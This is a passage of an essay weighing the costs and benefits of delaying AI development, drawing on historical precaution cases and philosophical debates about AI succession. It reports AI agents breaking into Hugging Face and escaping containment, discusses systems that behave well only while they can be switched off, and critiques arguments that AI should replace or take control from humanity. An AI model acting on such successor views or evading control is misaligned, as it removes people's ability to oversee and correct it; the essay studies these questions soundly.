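Suppose a disaster would stop AI development for five years, or about 260 weeks. A six-week safety check would then save more time than it takes, on average, if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than 6/260, or about 2.3 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the people the disaster would kill. If the halt would last only six months, the check would have to lower the chance by about 23 points, which few checks could do.

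Goldstein and his co-authors also think a disaster might lead to a ban, but they hope for a ban, while Thornhill fears an overreaction. The events of 2026 give both only modest support. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused briefly and calls for regulation grew, but the industry kept building. But the break-in killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to ten thousand deaths.

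### The least certain number

We know the number of people alive and the number who die each year to within a few per cent. The share of deaths that AI would prevent is much less certain, but it has to lie between none and all. The least certain number is *r*, the amount by which a delay reduces the risk. It could be several percentage points or almost nothing, and it could be negative if a careless rival takes the lead.

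Researchers could measure what extra time achieves by giving some teams two weeks and others eight to find harmful aims that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. If the teams with more time find many more of these aims and can remove them, the extra time helps. If both do equally badly, the extra six weeks are probably wasted, at least with present methods. The experiment would not show how likely extinction is, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a model develops by itself, but it would be better evidence than a general impression that more time helps.

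Companies that delay could also say beforehand which faults they hope to fix, then run the same tests before and after the delay, adding some at the end that their engineers have not seen. Outside evaluators could check whether competitors also slowed down or used the time to catch up. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run would be a good first case, because the company could publish what its researchers found in the extra weeks and what they could not fix.

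## What past precautions cost and prevented

It will take years to measure what extra time achieves in AI research, but people have been holding back other technologies for more than a century. Precaution fails when people guard against a harm that isn't real (a false alarm) or don't guard against one that is (a missed alarm). Accelerationists mostly cite cases in which people lost a lot by being cautious, while their opponents cite warnings that people ignored.

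### Golden rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 researchers produced a genetically modified rice that also makes it in the grain, turning the grain yellow. Lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Opponents feared that the rice would harm people's health, spread its genes to other crops and make it easier to introduce more profitable modified plants.

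In June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to stop its campaign against Golden Rice. The *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*, published by Support Precision Agriculture, ends by asking how many poor people must die before we consider this a "crime against humanity". In law, that phrase refers to a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which poorly describes a campaign by people who sincerely think a crop is dangerous. The letter also attributes one to two million deaths a year to vitamin A deficiency. That looks far too high, since a 2015 study in *The Lancet Global Health* estimated that the deficiency caused about 106,000 child deaths in 2013.

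The economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. Going by their figures for India's total burden of vitamin A deficiency, that is very roughly equivalent to 45,000 to 65,000 child deaths. They used the pessimistic scenario from earlier research, in which the rice removes only about 9% of that burden. *Genetic Engineering for the Poor* (2008), the Indian study they relied on, concluded that the rice could remove more than half with broad public support.

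Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. Let *B* be the net benefit of introducing the rice, *μ* the yearly discount rate, *h* the yearly chance of settling whether the feared cost is real, and *q* the chance that it is not. Waiting is then worthwhile if the feared cost is greater than

*B* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*μ* + *h*)

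With a discount rate of about 3%, a 10% yearly chance of an answer and a 50% chance that the fear is false, the fraction is 0.61. To justify waiting, the government would have had to fear a cost of about 1.7 billion dollars. The fraction falls as the yearly chance of an answer rises, so a smaller feared cost can justify waiting if the answer is likely to come soon. The same reasoning would favour a pause in AI development if researchers could expect to learn something during it, and would count against a pause otherwise.

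The weakest part of the estimate is its starting date. Wesseler and Zilberman assume the rice was ready in 2002, but some early versions contained only about a twentieth as much beta-carotene as the best later ones. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists had caused the delay, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Golden rice had done badly in Philippine test plots, and by 2016 nobody had applied for approval there. Meanwhile, the Philippines had sharply reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

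Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Each genetic modification needed its own expensive approval, so developers worked on one at a time instead of testing many together. This explanation is plausible, but the number of deaths caused by regulation remains very uncertain.

The later delay in the Philippines has a clearer cause. Regulators issued a permit for commercial planting in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state institute that helped develop the rice. The Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024. The judges acknowledged "comprehensive literature" showing that genetically modified foods are safe, but they thought other studies and anecdotes meant that serious risks could not be ruled out. One witness, a doctor, had seen more skin disease in communities near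 modified corn but admitted that he had not been able to do a complete study. The judges put the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the status quo. They applied the precautionary principle because they found uncertainty and the possibility of serious and irreversible harm, conditions that do not cover the harm done by withholding the rice.

The court had a better point when it said regulators had not followed their own rules on monitoring and risk assessment, but its remedy had no end date. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that planting must wait until government agencies submit "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". The ruling was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo*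 (2025).

In April 2026, Philippine regulators approved another modified rice, rich in iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by the pro-biotechnology organisation ISAAA. The farmers' network MASIPAG, which had led the case against golden rice, wants this approval suspended too, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*.

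None of this makes the opponents of golden rice traitors to humanity, because they appear to believe what they say. A campaigner who kept repeating a claim they knew was false would be harder to defend. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about three kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that this assumes the child gets no vitamin A from anything else.

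### Germany's reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's seventeen reactors. Now it feared a rare accident that could force whole towns to evacuate, so it closed eight of them in 2011 and decided to close the rest. The last three shut in April 2023.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They inferred these deaths from studies of air pollution's health effects, rather than counting individual cases. In the version published in 2022, they put the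 total cost of the phase-out at three to eight billion euros a year, most of it from the deaths.

It is much harder to say what the phase-out prevented. German reactors might have run safely for decades or had a terrible accident. Jarvis and his colleagues think officials would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to judge the closures worthwhile. As supporters could argue, the phase-out may have helped win public backing for wind and solar power, which would save lives later, but Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

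Reactors do sometimes melt down, so this was not exactly a false alarm. But the government seems to have examined the danger it was removing much more closely than the one that replaced it, which is the mistake Sunstein warns about. People who want to hold back an AI model should likewise consider what its users will turn to. Users who go back to an older, safer model may lose little except convenience, but if they switch to a careless competitor, the precaution may make everyone less safe.

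In his manifesto, Andreessen says the precautionary principle was invented to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He is wrong about the principle's origin. The West German officials who developed it, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, were mainly worried about pollution, especially dirty air, and in the early 1970s their government was planning many new reactors.

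His claim has a small basis in fact. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 already required operators to take precautions (*Vorsorge*) against damage, but one purpose of that law was to promote nuclear power. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in a case about a new type of reactor at Kalkar, ruling that citizens had to accept the very small risks that remained after every precaution practical reason required. Opponents of nuclear power did later appeal to precaution, and Andreessen may be right that the world built too few reactors. But that would be an objection to how people used the principle, and it wouldn't show why the principle was invented.

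### The malaria vaccine

RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine to receive a general recommendation from the World Health Organization, dates from 1987. Its final large trial ran from 2009 to 2014 and enrolled 15,459 children in seven African countries. Among those who started the course at five to seventeen months old, four doses prevented about 36% of malaria cases over four years.

In the same age group, the trial's researchers also counted 21 cases of meningitis among vaccinated children and one in a comparison group half the size. Nobody could explain how the vaccine would cause meningitis, so the difference might have been chance. In July 2015 the European Medicines Agency judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but the WHO's advisers wanted pilot programmes before wider use.

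The malaria vaccine pilots began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. The earlier excess of meningitis did not reappear, and the WHO recommended the vaccine for broad use in October 2021. Researchers later found that deaths from all causes except injury fell by about 13% among children in the pilot areas who were old enough to receive the vaccine.

Melissa Penny and colleagues estimated in 2016 that four doses of the vaccine would prevent about 484 deaths for every 100,000 children vaccinated. At that rate, it would have prevented about 4,800 deaths for every million children who missed it during the six years. The total number of preventable deaths is unclear, because the manufacturer could not have supplied every child in Africa and some health services would have taken years to start vaccinating.

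The pilots are easier to defend than the wait for them. Hundreds of thousands of children received the vaccine while researchers watched for harm, so people benefited during the test. But more than three years passed between the advisers' recommendation and the first dose, partly because the organisers had to find money and make arrangements with three governments. Nobody learned during those years whether the vaccine caused meningitis. A pause in AI development could lose time in the same way if companies stopped work before anyone had hired the testers or agreed on the tests.

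### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began marketing thalidomide in 1957 as a safe sedative, sold without a prescription. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often shortened or missing limbs, and many died in infancy.

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency weeks earlier. By law, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Merrell complained repeatedly to her superiors.

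Early in 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling after taking the drug for a long time. She wondered what a drug that damaged nerves might do to a foetus, and asked Merrell, the company seeking approval to sell it, to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell could not do so. In November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to malformations in babies, and its German manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it. Merrell had already given American doctors more than two million tablets for what it called clinical trials, and at least 17 children in the United States were harmed.

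Kelsey prevented most of the disaster without predicting it. She doubted the data and suspected the drug might damage nerves, and the delay gave others time to discover something worse. Her caution also did little harm, since it kept only another sedative off the market. But the decisive evidence came from children injured in countries that had been less careful. If AI caused a catastrophe everywhere at once, no regulator could learn from another country's mistake.

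The charge of betrayal might fit Grünenthal, which kept advertising thalidomide as safe after doctors had reported nerve damage. Patients relied on the company for honest information about its product, and if its managers knew the claim was false, they betrayed those patients. Kelsey was doing the job the public employed her to do, though Merrell thought her delay unreasonable.

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide helped lead to a 1962 law requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients, without making those drugs noticeably better. Other economists think research was already becoming harder, so Peltzman may have overstated the law's effect. Still, Kelsey's good decision about one drug does not show that every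 later rule did more good than harm.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and in October 1924 the additive poisoned and killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

US authorities took a precaution over leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference, the manufacturer suspended sales, and a committee of experts had about seven months to investigate. The committee compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not. It found no clear cases of poisoning and saw no good reason for a ban, but it warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades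 the industry paid for most of the research, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

Lead turned out to damage children's brains at levels far below those that make a garage worker ill. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. The United States stopped selling leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop, in 2021. Refiners had other ways to prevent engine knocking, including ethanol, so a ban in 1925 would have made fuel somewhat more expensive but would hardly have stopped people driving.

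The suspension failed because a seven-month study of adults could not detect slow damage to children. Short pauses in AI have the same weakness. A 60-day test may catch a model that breaks into computers, but not effects on schooling or employment that take ten years to appear. For slower harms, someone has to keep measuring after the pause ends and have the power to reopen the decision.

### Asilomar

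In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. One of them, Paul Berg, had planned to give bacteria genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents, until colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and almost everyone complied.

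In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would be postponed. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on this agreement in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence of safety accumulated. No known epidemic has come from this research.

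Berg remained proud of Asilomar. He thought the scientists had earned public trust by raising the danger themselves, and that this allowed the field to grow without much harsher laws. Watson came to regret his part in it. He thought they had frightened the public about a danger they had no evidence for, and had wasted years on needless rules.

The delay did some harm. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. But scientists working with Genentech got bacteria to produce human insulin that same year. They faced lighter restrictions because they made their insulin gene from chemicals. Patients could buy the insulin by 1983. It seems unlikely that the eight-month pause caused many deaths.

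Watson may be right that the danger was imaginary, but he knew this only afterwards. The better criticism is that molecular biologists were deciding how much risk to impose on everybody else. Asilomar also left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up a secret programme to develop such weapons with the new methods, so voluntary restraint among researchers offered no protection against a state that wanted to cheat.

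Asilomar is encouraging for AI in one respect, because competing biologists stopped together without a world government. But most of them worked at universities, and none had promised investors billions of dollars. They could also measure whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, whereas AI researchers have no equally reliable test of whether a model would stay under control.

### Counting the alarms

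Hand-picked examples cannot show which error is more common. The European Environment Agency tried to find out in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). In one chapter, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence showed that the danger was not real.

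Only four of the 88 cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. During the swine flu scare, authorities vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and a few hundred developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. Hansen and Tickner judged that most of the other 84 cases involved real risks, unsettled science, warnings that led to no regulation, or one risk exchanged for another.

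The review is useful evidence against the view that every environmental warning is hysteria. But a precaution can do more harm than good even when the danger is real, so the review does not show that 84 of the 88 precautions were wise. Germany's nuclear phase-out would not count as a false alarm under its definition, however many people died from coal smoke. Golden rice might remain among the unsettled cases as long as anyone disputed its safety. David Zaruk, who writes about risk as the Risk-Monger, has long objected to the agency's approach because he thinks it expects innovators to prove a degree of safety that nobody can prove.

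Both sides' lists also suffer from selection bias, meaning that the way people chose the cases affects the conclusion. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct, and governments ignore 30 of the correct ones. A historian who collects disasters that followed ignored warnings will find 30 cases, and the warning was correct in all of them. Someone who collects needless regulations could draw a much longer list from the other 950 warnings. Readers couldn't use either list to estimate how likely the next warning is to be correct.

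Lists of past errors tend to undercount patients who die because a drug was abandoned. Thalidomide's victims could show a court what had happened to them, but these patients leave no such record. The lists also have the opposite bias, understating the danger of too little caution, because nobody would survive human extinction to record it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it will survive a new technology.

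A fairer study would take every serious warning scientists published in, say, 1980 and follow them for forty years, including the forgotten ones. The results would still be only a rough starting point for AI, since most of those warnings would concern chemicals and drugs.

### Wildavsky's search for safety

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the usual way of counting false alarms missed how people become safer. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that the same things that harm us also protect us. Vaccines prevent disease but occasionally injure people, and jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. Since nobody can separate the good effects from the bad in advance, he thought people have to try things, notice mistakes and correct them.

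Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for a rule that nobody may try anything until they can show it will do no harm. He thought this rule would make people less safe, because it would deprive them of the benefits of new technology and the knowledge that comes from using it. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, to trying to anticipate every danger. A society with money, hospitals and varied industries can cope with many problems it failed to foresee.

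The history of RTS,S supports him. Researchers learned more about its safety by giving it to children under observation than they could have by debating the meningitis cases for another decade. The same reasoning favours releasing AI models gradually and studying what goes wrong. Engineers learned about containment from the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and most people would consider the harm it caused bearable.

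But trial and error works only under certain conditions, as the philosopher Robert Goodin had argued about nuclear power. People must be able to survive the errors, notice them in time and correct them. Leaded petrol met the first condition, at least for society as a whole, but failed the second for decades. An AI that permanently took control from people would fail the third. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense against dangers that are likely, serious and well understood. For larger and less certain dangers, he usually argued that many small trials expose problems before they grow. That would help with AI if weak systems failed in the same ways as strong ones, but a system that behaves well only while people can still switch it off would pass every small trial.

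### Which features carry over to AI

The cases differ in what would have happened if the technology had proved dangerous, who faced the danger, and how the caution was supposed to end.

| Case | Could people reverse the harm? | Who faced the danger? | When would the caution end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rice | Mostly, though some genes might spread | People who grew or ate it, and nearby farmers | After proof of safety, with no date |
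| German reactors | Not for decades, after a bad accident | People living in the region | Never |
| RTS,S | They could stop vaccinating, but not undo injuries | The children it was meant to protect | When the pilots gave results |
| Thalidomide | They could withdraw it, but not undo injuries | Patients and their unborn children | When Merrell supplied the evidence |
| Leaded petrol | They could remove the lead, but not undo brain damage | Nearly everyone, especially children | When the committee reported |
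| Asilomar | Perhaps not, if a dangerous microbe escaped | Laboratory workers, then possibly everyone | In stages, as evidence came in |

Releasing an AI model can be easier to reverse than releasing any of these technologies, or much harder. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, whereas Grünenthal had to recall pills from pharmacies in dozens of countries. But once the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot get them back. So golden rice is a poor argument against restricting publication of the most dangerous models, and thalidomide does little to justify a long delay before every small update.

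Caution matters more when a system moves fast, because there is less time to correct mistakes. Thalidomide was on sale for four years before Lenz warned about it, but the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. If regulators wait for clear evidence of harm, as they did with lead, a fast-moving system may already have done the damage.

The malaria vaccine's benefits and risks fell on the same children, so their parents had good reason to weigh both fairly. Leaded petrol is closer to AI because drivers and oil companies got most of the benefits while everybody breathed the fumes. Unlike leaded petrol, AI might help patients a great deal, but a catastrophe would also kill people who never use it.

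An end date is the easiest feature for legislators to copy. The biologists at Asilomar had a scheduled meeting and rules that others could relax as they learned more, while the developers of golden rice face a demand for proof, and opponents can always call what they provide insufficient. The regulator could extend the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law, so unless each extension required new evidence and a new end date, a short pause could become a ban that no legislature had voted for.

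## Who counts as humanity

Most of the people who stood to gain or lose from golden rice or leaded petrol were already alive. Decisions about AI may also affect people who could live millions of years from now, and perhaps minds that are not human. "Humanity" might therefore mean the people alive today, every generation still to come, the human species as a community that governs itself, or any minds that carry on what people value.

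Whether delaying AI would save lives overall can depend on who counts as humanity. If only people alive now count, a ten-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point loses more lives than it saves, assuming AI would have prevented a quarter of deaths during those years. If people not yet born also count, the same delay would save far more lives than it loses.

### Every generation still to come

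*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an extreme case for haste. Bostrom supposes that people will one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that each of its roughly ten trillion stars could support about ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

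Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible, should accept delays in technology that make extinction less likely. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay technology by years or decades, so it matters far more whether they ever settle the stars than when they start. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of it and extinction loses all of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

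Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing finds that high risks may be worth taking. This does not contradict his 2003 paper, because the two papers count different people. He had already written in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age first.

The argument about future generations justifies too much. It would let a government withhold a life-saving technology for ten thousand years to reduce risk by slightly more than one in a hundred thousand, a reduction nobody could measure. Hundreds of generations would die without the technology for the sake of people who might never exist.

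Counting future people as part of humanity fits badly with the idea of betrayal. Jonas thought the living have duties to people who will come after them, and a girl born in 2060 could complain about the world she had been left. But if humanity dies out in 2050, she is never born, so she never relies on anyone who could betray her. Extinction might still be the worst thing that could happen, even if most of what makes it so bad is not a wrong done to any particular person.

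### A future that belongs to machines

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life". AI would also originate on Earth, which allows an objection from Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI.

Barnett was addressing effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them argue that AI should be slowed because this would reduce existential risk, and even a small reduction outweighs any delay. Barnett replies that if an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle the galaxies, but an AI that killed everyone might settle them itself, and AI minds might have lives as good as ours. Utilitarians aren't supposed to care whose well-being it is, so Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that they officially reject.

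He calls everyone dying a disaster for the people alive at the time, but points out that delay also harms them, because their diseases go uncured for longer. He allows that a utilitarian case for delay could succeed, for example if AIs turned out not to be conscious, but thinks hardly anyone has made that case properly.

The objection defeats the astronomical argument only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as good as one run by people, or better. Suppose our best guess is that the AI future would be worth a share *v* of the human one. Lowering the chance of an AI takeover by *r* then saves *r* × (1 − *v*) of the future's value. Even if *v* is 99%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a million.

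Barnett says the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours and we have little evidence either way. If so, one slightly encouraging fact about AI minds should make a utilitarian hope that they replace us, and one discouraging fact should change her mind again. It is hard to trust a calculation about the fate of everyone alive when such weak evidence can reverse it.

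Barnett's critics reply that future people will share our biology and much of our upbringing, so they will probably care about many of the same things, while nothing comparable ties an AI to our values. Barnett answers that developers train AI on human writing, so it will not be a mind picked at random. That is true, but training on human writing did not stop AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

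Another critic argues that the living hold the future partly in trust, because earlier generations left them knowledge and institutions to pass on, and so the living have no right to give all of it to machines. This argument supports a charge of betrayal better than an appeal to the unborn does, because a trustee who gives away an inheritance betrays the person who left it. But earlier generations left no instructions about whether their heirs could be non-human.

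Barnett doubts that most people care much about the human species. He imagines a choice between a hundred happy years for everyone alive, after which they die painlessly and conscious aliens inherit the Earth, and two brutal years, after which everyone dies in pain and a new set of humans takes over. Most people would surely choose the hundred years, but that may be because they prefer happiness to misery. In a fairer test, everyone alive would get a hundred happy years either way, and people would choose whether aliens or their own great-grandchildren came next. I suspect few would be indifferent.

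### Williams and the human prejudice

Barnett treats a preference for humans as a hidden flaw in the argument for delay. The English philosopher Bernard Williams did not think it was a flaw. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that the preference need only mean that people matter to people. He accepts that humans have no cosmic importance, but points out that nothing else has any either, so the preference doesn't rank humans too high on some cosmic scale.

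Critics call this preference "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves seldom stopped at "he's white", but added false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" works as a reason on its own. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how rational the person is.

Williams admits that this difference does not prove the preference is justified. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they might work in an imaginary world. Savulescu also says that someone can object to speciesism because suffering is bad, without believing in a cosmic point of view.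 He seems right, because people can criticise their own loyalties from a human point of view, as they do when they decide that a father has favoured his son unfairly.

Williams's main example is about aliens, but it bears closely on AI. Kind, fair-minded aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies arrive and conclude that people would be better off without their prejudices, which cause so much trouble. In the harshest version, the aliens decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Some people collaborate on principle and others resist. Williams says that in the end the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He thinks the resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea people already have.

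Margalit thought humanity lacked a tie strong enough to betray, and this kind of loyalty could supply one. But loyalty has limits. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a neighbour's, but she may not set fire to the neighbour's house to keep her child warm. In the same way, people could refuse to hand their future to AI, but that would not entitle them to treat conscious AIs cruelly. Grau similarly thinks being human can matter morally without always mattering most.

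Williams also wrote that no other creature on Earth can argue back, so the only question about animals is how people should treat them. Chatbots already argue back, though nobody knows whether any of them means what it says. If some do, they will be more like his aliens than like animals, and people will have to ask how to live with them as well as how to treat them.

### Page, Musk and Sutton

The best-known accusation of speciesism is one that Elon Musk attributes to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. He repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission (Fortune, 2026). In testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and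 Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

This account comes from Musk, who was suing a company whose origins he traces to the quarrel. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) also attributes to Page the view that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", but most of what the public knows about Page's position comes from other people.

Musk's position has become harder to classify. He had long compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system, as a warning about machine intelligence. But *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that he now thinks humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) reports that when Anthropic banned repeated cruelty to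 its models in October, he wrote that cruelty to something that "believes it is experiencing pain" is wrong.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has publicly defended the successor view, saying that "we should not resist succession" and that it is arrogant to think the human form should last for ever, since earlier species gave way to ours. He is right that our species will probably not last for ever. But a population that changes slowly over a million years harms nobody, unlike an AI that kills eight billion people. People can also have good reason to resist something inevitable, as doctors do when they treat pneumonia in patients who will eventually die anyway.

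Sutton has also said that extinction would be acceptable if people really were "holding the universe back". Williams would reply that the universe has no goals, so people can't hold it back. If Sutton means only that AI minds might have better lives than ours, his claim makes sense, but he needs evidence about those lives.

### Fear of unfamiliar minds

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI comes from an evolved instinct to distrust creatures unlike ourselves. He prefers to think of AIs as "mind children", descendants without our genes who could still inherit our humour, stories, markets and laws. He thinks parents who feared their children this much would be making a mistake.

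Hanson's warning is useful, because strangeness is poor evidence of danger. Williams made a similar point by imagining benevolent aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms. But an instinctive fear can still be correct, as with snakes. To show that people are prejudiced, Hanson would need to show that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill their elders or seize their property. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to worry about AI that doesn't depend on how strange it seems.

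The comparison with children also leaves out who the parents would be. If a few companies raise the next intelligent species according to their own plans, a farmer in Bolivia may reasonably say that it is not her child.

### Suicidal compassion

In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of blissful AIs. He agrees with Barnett about what impartial utilitarianism implies. Barnett thinks this should make utilitarians doubt the usual case for delay, while Hendrycks thinks it makes them an "insider threat".

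He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally better, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These percentages are Critch's own impression, and the essay does not support them with a survey. David Krueger made a similar claim about the industry in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca.

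The essay also quotes a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss digital minds that could get far more well-being from the same resources than people can. One compromise they consider gives such minds 99.99% of the resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks says this would leave people in "a terrarium". That depends on what is being divided. Humans would get about a billion stars if it were the supercluster in *Astronomical Waste*, but about 15,000 square kilometres, half the size of Belgium, if it were the Earth's land.

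Other evidence is closer to actual decisions. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has proposed handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", because they would be more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy, and many people loyal to humanity might prefer a kind AI to a cruel dictator.

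The weakest evidence concerns personal ties. Anthropic's president is married to a co-founder of two leading effective altruist organisations, and her brother Dario Amodei once shared a house with him. This shows that the movement has had influence at the company, but not that anyone there would sacrifice humanity for happy machines. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He fears they would accept some risk of it if voters decided to keep AI under human control permanently.

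Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One wrote that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian may want people to stay in charge because AIs might feel nothing or suffer. The same person complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes where it leads, as a slave owner might have done. Another attacked his alternative, Eigenism, under which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. According to this critic, a table in the theory's founding paper gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

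Hendrycks has shown that some influential people take the successor view seriously, or hold theories that could lead to it, but not that anyone has acted on it. An engineer who argues in a seminar that AI should inherit the Earth betrays nobody. But if she took a job guarding a powerful model, let the public rely on her, and then secretly set it free, she would meet every condition for betrayal, no matter how much she loved the model.

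He wants the government to eventually block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, which would mean judging employees by their philosophy. A rule that no single person may release a model or change its aims would be fairer, and it would also stop an engineer who had taken a bribe.

### Waiting for the sake of both

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors. They want to wait to build superintelligence for the sake of both humans and AIs, because they expect one built in a hurry to kill everyone and then do nothing worthwhile with the universe. They think it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would probably pursue some accidental goal left over from its training and prevent any other civilisation from arising.

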